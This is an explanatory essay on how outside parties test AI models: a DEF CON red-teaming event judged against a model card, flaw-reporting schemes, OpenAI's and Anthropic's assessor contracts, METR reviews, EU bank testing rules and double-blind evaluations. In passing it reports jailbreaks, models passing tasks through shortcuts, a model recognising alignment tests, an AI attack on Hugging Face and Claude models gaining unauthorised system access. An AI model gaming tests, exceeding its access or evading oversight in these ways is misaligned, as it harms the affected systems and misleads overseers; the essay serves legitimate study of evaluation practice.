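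Staff from the developer, Ai2, and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, made the first ruling as a "vendor panel" that played the part of the company. According to AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, testers were paid if their report changed the model's documentation. Testers could appeal to the organisers, and AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* promised that several independent experts would settle disputes.

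According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' and judges' own account, the 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* puts the payout at $7,850, paid to 48 people. *To Err is AI* gives no total for accepted reports or for appeals. It describes volunteers who took the testers' side and discussed reports with the panel, but no case in which an independent expert overruled the panel. The event is therefore much better evidence about judging reports against a model card than about appeals.

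Many participants came from security, where one working example is enough to prove a flaw. They sent in single prompts, and the panel returned most reports at the first stage as insignificant. During the first day, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, the panel raised the main bounty tenfold to $500 and added a $50 tier for a single valid prompt. It then reviewed every report again and paid more than 20 bounties. Most were for jailbreaks, which testers could mass-produce to collect $50 each, so the panel stopped accepting them in the $50 tier. A tester could still earn $500 with a jailbreak by showing that it worked generally enough to require a change to the card.

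In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Farley describes going through this process while fairly new to AI. When the panel asked which part of the model card a report contradicted, and by how much, Farley had to go to the judges' table and ask what a model card was. After the rules changed, Farley ran 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted the results at three in the morning. The panel asked for more data, received it, and paid $500. Farley's work led to a new warning on the card that a certain way of altering prompts cut the refusal rate for malicious requests from 90% to between 66% and 72%. Time ran out on another report because it lacked the statistics. Farley earned $2,350 in all. McGregor and colleagues' paper describes an unnamed "security engineer" who earned the same sum and who, they think, would have given up without the early $50 payments.

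While handling reports, the judges also discovered that WildGuard was set up more permissively than they expected. When it flagged something, it prompted OLMo again with instructions to refuse, but OLMo didn't always refuse. Many reports reflected this set-up, which the testers couldn't see. The judges also had to decide whether an answer was harmful when that depended on the user's intentions or country. Reports in foreign languages were hard to grade, so from the second day the judges accepted only English ones. That was practical for a weekend, but a real developer with the same rule would receive no usable reports about how its model responds in the languages most of the world uses.

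This process depended on a cooperative developer. The panel offered coaching, was in the room for two days and wanted people to win. It also had little to lose, since a successful report cost at most a few hundred dollars and added some text to the model card. A company whose share price depended on the rulings might spend less time helping people with their reports.

### A developer can claim less

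Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the grand prize for the best single report. In *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, Shea-Blymyer (2024) writes that the breakthrough came from attacking the model card instead of the model. The card didn't mention legal advice. Shea-Blymyer asked OLMo to summarise a nonexistent Nevada law called the "AI Sanitation Bill", and it did. The panel liked the first eight prompts but wanted 20, so Shea-Blymyer wrote 12 more about other imaginary laws.

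In response, the panel added a warning to the model card that OLMo might accidentally give professional advice and wasn't a substitute for a qualified professional. OLMo itself didn't change. McGregor and colleagues argue that the warning makes responsible users much less likely to repeat known incidents in which lawyers filed invented case law. That seems optimistic, because lawyers who don't check whether a case exists probably don't read model cards either. Other Ai2 documentation, which the participants hadn't seen, had already disclaimed legal advice, so the verdict depended on which document the judge used, as it did with Meta's conflicting standards.

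Judging developers by their own claims has considerable advantages. Nobody has to agree on a universal definition of harm first, and a company can't easily complain that its own words are unfair. But a company that makes few claims has few to violate, and it can respond to a successful report by claiming even less. Cattell and colleagues compare Meta's long model card for Llama 2 with the short one for an early model from Mistral, a French developer, and call Mistral's too incomplete for a process like theirs. Mistral had an innocent reason, since it meant the model as a base for others to build on, but another company could write the same card to limit what it can be judged on.

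The DEF CON event avoided this problem by design. McGregor and colleagues describe the claims on OLMo's card as "intentionally lofty and unachievable", and at the opening the organisers jokingly told the hackers they would find nothing wrong. AI Village also kept the card short on detail and rewarded people who found something missing from it, as Shea-Blymyer did. This closed some of the loophole, but it meant the panel again had to use its judgment, deciding what an honest document ought to include as well as comparing behaviour with the document.

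Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause for general-purpose models. Once a certain share of users, or a certain number of deployments, relies on a model for some purpose, that purpose comes within scope even if the developer never claimed it. The company or an outside body would review the list of common uses every few months. This would stop a developer from disowning legal advice while millions of people ask for it. However, they don't set the threshold, and the developer has the usage data. If the threshold were 1% of users on a service with 500 million, four million people could be asking about their leases and visas without legal advice counting as a common use.

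McGregor and colleagues discuss stricter documentation, in which the company lists the uses it supports and treats every other use as unsupported. This resembles safety engineering, where someone has to make a case that a machine is safe for a particular job. They think a mixture of permitted and forbidden uses is probably best. A buyer can at least compare the list with the advertising. If a company sells an assistant for everything but supports only three uses, customers will rely on the advertising.

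After two of these events, Cattell was more pessimistic about model cards. In an essay in the *Hackers' Almanack*, Cattell argues that nobody can properly red-team a model in public while the documentation of its intended behavior is so fragmented and the evaluations in that documentation are so inadequate. AI Village still kept the approach. For *Generative Red Team 3*, it planned to use several models built for different tasks, each with a card as its scope document. A narrower task should make it easier to agree on what the model is supposed to do.

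### Proposals and their adoption

In 2025, 34 specialists in fields including machine learning, law and security proposed a wider set of changes in *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by two of them, Longpre and Appel, summarises the plan. People who find flaws would fill in a standard report giving the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates and, for bad outputs, how often they occur. Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there was evidence they had broken the rules of engagement. Bounties would cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. A Disclosure Coordination Center would receive reports and pass them to every company affected, because a flaw in one model often turns up in others.

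By mid-2026, Longpre and colleagues had built a working version of the standard report, an open-source form called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations. It seemed necessary because, in the 12 existing systems they surveyed, forms had anywhere from 7 to 53 fields and only 3 systems let people report anonymously. Researchers who found a flaw that affected several developers had to fill in several forms, and there was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors.

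FLARE-AI has six required questions and up to 30 fields. It accepts reports of every kind of flaw and gives separate guidance for child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal to possess even as evidence. Someone who finds a flaw can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT, MITRE and others helped develop it, and several of them have committed to connecting their systems to it. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

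FLARE-AI does part of the coordination centre's job by delivering reports, but it doesn't rule on them. Its main use in a dispute is probably to send extra copies of the report. If the finder also sends one to an independent incident database, a record exists outside the company even if the developer closes the report as intended behaviour.

Developers have been slower to adopt the rest. OpenAI's safety bounty is a real step towards broader scope, particularly for agents, but all three of the developers above still exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties. Anthropic promises researchers weaker protection than Longpre and Appel asked for, because the company alone decides who acted in good faith. None of the three has included Cattell and colleagues' independent panel in its published bounty rules. Of all the proposals, the panel would take the most control away from developers, and it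 has the least evidence behind it because the 2024 event showed so little about appeals.

### Would developers drown?

Wider eligibility could bring developers more reports than they can read. A service that gives ten million replies a day and fails once in a thousand produces 10,000 failures a day, and each could become a report. AI Village worried before its event about being swamped. The event drew only 200 reports, but CSET saw the judges work nonstop all weekend to get through them. McGregor and colleagues compare each ruling to a small peer review. Some reports need a lawyer or a chemist to judge them, and the panel was lucky to have suitable experts nearby.

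So developers do need eligibility rules. Requiring evidence, such as 20 different prompts with a success rate for each, discourages lazy reports on every subject, whereas excluding jailbreaks removes careful reports along with lazy ones. The second-day rules at DEF CON were a reasonable compromise because they ended easy payouts for single jailbreaks but still paid for a well-supported one. McGregor and colleagues also recommend quick checks before a full review, a template showing what a good report looks like, and a reputation system that filters out people who have submitted nonsense before.

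Evidence rules are hard for ordinary users to meet. Someone who got dangerous medical advice has one transcript and doesn't want to write 19 more prompts. FLARE-AI handles this better than the DEF CON rubric did, because its first question is whether the flaw has already caused harm, and if it has, the report follows a separate path for incidents. A developer could sensibly require statistics for bounty claims but accept a single transcript from someone who has been hurt.

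Developers can also count reports they don't pay for. A company that can't afford a bounty for every jailbreak could still publish how many reports it received and how many it closed as out of scope, already known, impossible to reproduce or intended behaviour. If it closed most of them as intended behaviour, outsiders would have good reason to ask how the company decides what is intended.

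## What outside testers may examine and publish

Someone who files a flaw report usually knows only what the public can see of a system. Developers also give invited outside organisations access that the public doesn't have, and cite the results as independent testing. "Independent" can mean that the testers may choose the question, that they have the access to answer it, or that they may publish the answer. A contract can grant any of these without the others.

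The bank in the earlier example could hire an outside firm to test its chatbot and truthfully announce an independent test, even if it limited what the firm could examine or publish. If the bank asks only about fraud, even a firm that does excellent work may never look at the advice the chatbot gives pensioners. If the firm can investigate any question but has access only to the public app, it can't examine the payment tool's records. And if the firm can see everything and discovers that the tool sends money to the wrong people, the contract may stop it from telling anyone.

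### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with external assessors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work. Some organisations run their own tests on models before release, some review OpenAI's methods, and individual experts try a model on tasks from their field and fill in surveys.

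The organisations that ran their own tests seem to have had a fair amount of freedom over method and access. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged tests in areas such as deception and cyberattacks, and outside teams used their own methods. Some received versions of the model without its safeguards, and some could read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

The terms on publication are stricter. According to the excerpts, assessors may use their work for research and academic publication only if the use is non-commercial and doesn't disclose OpenAI's confidential information, and OpenAI approves it in writing before any publication or disclosure.

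Confidential information includes unreleased models and whatever an assessor discovers by using them. Many of these findings stop being confidential if the model is public by the date the assessor proposes to publish. But the definition also covers unreleased "versions and snapshots", and assessors often test an early version. On a literal reading, if OpenAI fixes a fault and releases a later version, the findings about the early one stay confidential, even though they would show readers what the safety work had changed.

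Another excerpt makes the agreement's terms confidential too, so an assessor bound by it couldn't tell readers about its other restrictions. A further clause ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then most people will have stopped using the model.

OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both reasons are sensible, since an assessor can misread a result or publish something useful to attackers. The published clause doesn't limit OpenAI to those reasons, but OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and other clauses may set that limit. Several assessors have published reports after this review, including METR and Apollo Research, which both test advanced models. OpenAI's right of approval therefore hasn't prevented all publication, but outsiders can't count the reports that assessors never submitted or that OpenAI didn't approve.

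OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and some decline. Payment never depends on the results, which removes the most direct incentive to please OpenAI. But assessors may still want to be invited back, including those who decline payment, because they need access to the next model just as much.

### The gpt-oss review

In the same year, for example, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement when it reviewed how OpenAI tested the risks of gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and retrain. Before releasing the model, OpenAI trained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to find out whether a malicious group could push it past the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's safety rules.

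OpenAI limited METR's recommendations to additional tests and ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had also allowed recommendations for reducing the danger. Each recommendation had to bear on catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. This deadline excluded any problem that would take a month to investigate, however serious, though having a deadline before a release is understandable. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

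METR had more access to information than control over which questions it examined. It saw an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests, though the transcripts came from a different model, o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's table lists eight as implemented, and METR considered one of its six most urgent requests only partly addressed.

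METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High capability, which amounts to asking what counts as a failure. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so METR thought the fourth might be decisive. OpenAI replied that it made the decision through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them.

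METR reports that OpenAI's review of METR's draft changed none of its conclusions. METR made one material edit, removing a mention of differences between OpenAI's published paper and the earlier draft of that paper from its discussion of the thresholds. OpenAI requested the edit because it treats drafts as confidential. Readers therefore know that OpenAI didn't give clear criteria, but not what changed between the draft and the paper.

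METR disclosed the edit, which is a good reason to believe what it says about the conclusions. Still, the edit removed evidence on the point where METR and OpenAI disagreed, and readers can't judge for themselves how much it mattered.

### From the playbook to "employee-like access"

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives advice on how to test models and report the results. Its main recommendation is that a report should state what claim the test was meant to support, how the assessor set it up, and how the assessor checked for effects that could distort the result.

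Some of the playbook's examples show why assessors need more than a list of scores. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and without those passes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might keep OpenAI from releasing it. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test. Without access to the reasoning, Apollo could have reported only the reassuring finding that the model answered correctly.

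The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The institute was free to choose its attack, but OpenAI supplied the malicious requests used to judge whether the attack succeeded.

The playbook doesn't settle how outsiders should test for misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend), and this soon became the main subject of argument. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said it would set up a programme of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in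 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, dates the promise to 12 September.

The case for this kind of access is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Severe risks may also come from models a company uses internally long before release, and those risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model. Apollo would benefit from more of this work, but its point about timing doesn't depend on that.

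*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reached a similar conclusion in the same month. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and a clear way to escalate concerns. It also treats scope, information gathering and disclosure as separate design questions, so a developer that does well on one may still fall short on the others.

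On 22 September OpenAI published four areas for outside assessment and seven principles for conducting it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the first area is OpenAI's safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. It consists of safety claims, specific statements that evidence can test, and should state its assumptions and the remaining risk. The second area covers safeguards, including whether they survive jailbreaks.

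Under the principles, developers would get time to fix findings before publication, as they do in coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and could request redactions. OpenAI also wanted assessors to challenge its assumptions and identify risks it had missed. But an assessor who starts from a safety case has to spend time on the claims the developer chose before looking for anything else.

### The November agreements

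On 16 November OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have different questions and different access:

| Assessor | Main question | Agreed access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards detect it? | Selected released and unreleased models, training and monitoring records, and some researchers |
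| Goodfire | What can a model's internal workings reveal about problems during training? | Researchers work inside OpenAI with Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests miss? | Samples of saved model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting credit through shortcuts)? | A handful of models and their reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |

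METR seems to have the most freedom within its subject. According to the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR can set its own priorities and adjust its searches and experiments as it goes. But it has to stay within one selected training run, so it needs a new agreement to pursue a suspicion in another run.

Goodfire's arrangement is the least like an independent test. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire turned down. The work may still be very useful to OpenAI.

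*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce accepts no payment for the six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

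If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. This is better than appealing to the manager who refused the request, but the committee, which Transluce describes as independent, is still part of OpenAI's governance. Transluce has no outside body to appeal to, such as the panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed for people who report flaws.

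Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. The board's committee will get the complete report.

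This last restriction is the most serious. Assessors were let inside because dangerous behaviour may appear before release, yet if Transluce finds such behaviour in an unreleased model, the public report can't cover that model. OpenAI has legitimate secrets about models it hasn't announced, but it could protect most of them and still let an assessor publish a sentence saying it had found a serious problem in an unreleased model.

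Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo plans two public reports. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, a right it calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential.

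The right to mention a redaction is a clear improvement on the general right of approval in the 2025 excerpts. A reader who knows that OpenAI removed important evidence can trust the conclusion less, but still can't tell whether that evidence would have made OpenAI look better or worse.

### Staff contacts and narrow scopes

Critics said the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx thought interviews were important because employees can tell assessors what the assessors are missing. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages.

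OpenAI's terms for Apollo control how its assessors talk with OpenAI employees. OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance. If anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns in discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

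The rule on confirmation is reasonable, since one employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. The approved list is harder to defend, because an employee with a serious concern about the company is probably the one who least wants it to know they spoke to the assessors. The company also chooses who is on the list, so it partly decides which problems the assessors hear about.

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak knew first-hand how OpenAI worked with outsiders but was hardly neutral, because OpenAI had fired Korbak and two other safety employees that autumn. Transluce, which has no such dispute with OpenAI, also wrote that its access wasn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

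OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the list, and they had a way to get official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz, who thinks the programme breaks Altman's promise, gives OpenAI credit for choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord.

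Deep access to a narrow subject may be enough for an assessor to answer a narrow question, but it doesn't justify a broader conclusion.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing how much Apollo could examine. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give, and objected to Apollo trying to influence the decision while discussions continued. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot didn't meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

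As at the Iowa courthouse, the parties had announced an agreement and then disagreed about what it covered. Chen's mention of "initial" access may mean that OpenAI planned to widen it later, since the assessment has two stages. But OpenAI's announcement listed four claims for Apollo to assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, which here means working against their developers' intentions.
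2. Strong tests and red-teaming don't bring out subversion.
3. Models haven't attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could say something about the first claim for one model, but almost nothing about the third, because that claim covers everything the models have done inside the company. Nightingale also considered the access insufficient to assess the claims.

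Apollo's announcement phrases the same four items as questions, such as whether subversion occurs during internal deployment. The difference in wording could affect the result. An assessor with little access who finds nothing can report no evidence against OpenAI's claim, and readers will probably take that as mild support for it. The same assessor would have to answer Apollo's questions with "we don't know".

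### Anthropic's evaluators and METR's pilot

Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access came before Altman's. Its work with METR in 2026 involved very different terms from one review to the next.

For a review that METR published in October, the reviewers had only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR started the work before Anthropic announced its new programme, and that they didn't have the access the programme described. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after the company's feedback but kept its conclusions.

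METR had much more material for a November review. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes a "high-access assessment" for which Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and extensive other data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. These publication terms resemble those that Apollo and Transluce later announced with OpenAI.

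Preparing data for an outsider can uncover problems before the outsider reads any of it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A setup error had given the models internet access, although their instructions described a simulation. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

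Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. The episode suggests that the company's own search was better because it expected an outside reader. It also shows how much an assessor depends on whoever assembles the records, because METR could hardly have asked for transcripts that Anthropic had overlooked.

A developer can also limit publication by withdrawing from a test. In 2026 METR ran a pilot with several companies that allowed participants to withdraw silently. This probably makes companies more willing to join, and a first pilot with a few volunteers may be better than none. But if six companies joined a pilot like this and the two with the worst results withdrew, readers would see four respectable results and have no reason to suspect that any were missing. OpenAI's assessors announced their projects at the start, so it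 would be much harder for them to stop without people asking why.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

The October review is the clearest example of an outsider testing a developer's own claim. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

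Similarly, an engineer could agree that a bridge is safe today because only bicycles use it, but reject the calculation that it can carry lorries. If the owner then announced that an independent engineer had found the bridge safe, a lorry driver who heard this would be badly misled. Limited capability may no longer be a reason to consider the next model safe, whereas a sound argument about safeguards or training might last longer.

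The section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that METR reviewed has eight main claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four weaker claims, each that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models and an assessment of their alignment.

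Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose one piece of evidence lowers someone's estimated probability of hidden misalignment from 50% to 20%. A second, independent piece of the same strength would lower it to about 6%. If the second piece has the same weakness as the first, the probability stays close to 20%. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That could undermine both the alignment assessment and the company's experience with earlier models, so the two shouldn't count as fully separate evidence.

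A review can still be useful when the developer frames the question, because the developer's claim gives the reviewer something definite to challenge. Anthropic had to write down its reasons, and METR could publicly reject them while accepting the conclusion. An assessor with complete freedom might have spent the time on a question that didn't affect any decision.

How a developer frames its question to reviewers affects which finding readers hear first. "METR agrees that the risk was low" is accurate and suits the developer, while METR's criticism takes longer to explain. If Anthropic had asked whether its evidence was strong enough to rule out dangerous misalignment, the short answer from the same reviewers, reading the same document, would have been no. A client who commissions this kind of review should ask for separate verdicts on the conclusion and the argument, and ask what would have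 to change for the conclusion to stop being true.

The framing also limits what the reviewer can check. One of Anthropic's eight claims is that its threat modelling is sufficient. A reviewer who has only the report can think of a missing threat, but can't find one that appears only in the company's records or that a worried employee would mention. The internal version did help Jurkovic and colleagues, because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

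METR had more access for its November review and disagreed with Anthropic more strongly. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the use of AI to speed up AI research, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The extra access may not explain the stronger disagreement, because the two reviews covered different risks. In both reviews, METR tested a conclusion that Anthropic had written. In November, it also had to use a threshold that Anthropic had set and had revised since its previous risk report, though METR could dispute whether the models had crossed it.

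## Having an independent body set the objectives

An outsider can influence what a test looks for only if the tested party gives up part of that decision. Better access and publication rights aren't enough by themselves. Financial supervisors in the EU already make banks share this decision, although the banks know far more about their own systems than the supervisors do.

### How a supervisor checks a bank's scope

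The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires certain financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing. Testers imitate the criminals or hostile states most likely to attack that particular firm. They attack the live systems that customers depend on, and only a small control team inside the firm knows about it. Article 26 of the Act creates the duty, and the European Commission's 2025 technical standards, Delegated Regulation 2025/1190, set out the procedure. In outline:

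1. The authority picks the firms that have to run a test, normally at least every three years.
2. The firm identifies its critical or important functions, such as payments, and the systems behind them, including outsourced ones. It then proposes which functions the test should cover.
3. The authority validates the scope.
4. A threat intelligence provider from outside the firm studies who might attack it and how, and proposes scenarios. The head of the control team chooses at least three, with input from the authority's test managers. At most one may rest on something other than this intelligence, such as a kind of attack nobody has seen yet.
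5. The testers write a plan of attack. Once the authority has approved it, they attack for at least 12 weeks.
6. The firm sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs. The authority confirms in writing that the test met the legal requirements.

The firm hires the testers, but Article 27 limits its choice to people with a good reputation, proven expertise and insurance. A firm may use its own staff if the authority agrees, but it must use outsiders for every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use outsiders.

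The firm still makes most of the proposals and pays for everything. The authority's main power is to refuse a scope that leaves out something important. In the invented bank example, the scope left out the chatbot's payment tool because it moves real money. A supervisor would probably refuse that scope for the same reason. This is close to Herrera's 2006 suggestion that the financial auditor should choose the systems.

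The supervisor would have been much less help with the bank's other exclusions. Threat-led tests look for ways to break into a firm or disrupt it, so the 60 transcripts of bad financial advice would still not have been counted.

### What would carry over to AI

The division of labour in a DORA test would carry over fairly well to AI. The authority needs enough expertise to notice a gap in the scope and to tell a good excuse from a bad one, but it doesn't have to design the attack or know the firm's systems best. This weakens an objection critics of AI regulation often raise, that officials don't understand the technology. An AI regulator could ask why a developer had tested a model without its search tool, for example, even if the regulator couldn't build either.

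Taking the scenarios from an outside provider may be even more useful. For an AI product, the provider could study incident reports, customer complaints and records of misuse. Someone who read complaints about chatbots before testing Meta's would have had a decent chance of asking whether the characters claimed to be real people. Past evidence is less helpful for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. DORA partly addresses this by allowing one speculative scenario, but a test for biological weapons or loss of control might need mostly speculative ones.

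The idea of a critical function is harder to transfer to AI. A bank can list the services that would cause serious trouble if they stopped, but a general-purpose chatbot has millions of uses, and the developer may not have planned for the ones that matter most. The "common use" clause that Cattell and colleagues proposed for flaw reports could fill this gap if the regulator got the usage data and set the threshold for common use.

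Failure is also easier to judge in bank tests. The technical standards follow TIBER-EU, a testing framework from Europe's central banks, in which the parties agree on "flags" for the testers to capture, such as the ability to change a payment. A stranger clearly should not be able to do that. Applying the same procedure to toxic replies or bad advice would produce a validated scope, but people would still disagree about whether each transcript showed a failure.

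A three-year testing cycle suits a bank's payment system better than an AI model, which its developer may replace within months. An AI regulator would have to tie the tests to new models or major changes rather than a fixed schedule.

The findings from a DORA test go to the authority, not to the public. That is reasonable for a bank, because the details could help thieves and the supervisor can make the bank fix the problem. Without such a supervisor, the same secrecy would mean only the developer could act on the findings. The authority's written confirmation could also mislead people, because it certifies only that the firm followed the procedure. A firm could receive one even if testers had broken into every system they tested.

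### Questions that Google couldn't read

An assessor can also take control of the test prompts by hiding them from the developer, who could otherwise train the model on them, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of a certain kind of prompt, and its developer has seen 60% of the test prompts and fixed the model's answers to only those. The measured failure rate will be 4%, but customers who write their own prompts of that kind will still get harmful answers 10% of the time.

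Assessors usually send their prompts through the developer's own service, where the developer could read them. They could keep the prompts private by running the model themselves, but then the developer would have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a technical report by Google, its assessors and their technical partners, describes a way to protect both the prompts and the weights. The group tried it on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

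There were two assessors. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is an organisation that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. The other was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* gives a detailed account of the procedure, drawing on the technical report and AVERI's own description:

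1. Google and the assessor each supplied code, and each approved what the other's code could do. They could hide the parts that contained trade secrets, but the hidden parts were supposed to use only approved functions with no route to the network.
2. The prompts and the model's weights went, encrypted, into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read.
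3. The hardware produced cryptographic evidence of which code was running.
4. The model answered the prompts inside the enclave, and the results went only to the party the two sides had agreed on beforehand.

In AVERI's test, AVERI alone decrypted the answers and graded them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google didn't see either assessor's prompts or the model's responses to them. OpenMined made the software, so it has an interest in presenting the test as a success, and Google was among its early funders. But Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) agree on the main point in Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, writing that Google couldn't see the prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

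This is a considerable advance on the UK institute's test of GPT-5.5, in which OpenAI supplied the malicious requests. It also improves on a 2024 trial of the same software by Anthropic and the UK institute. That trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset, so neither side risked exposing secrets.

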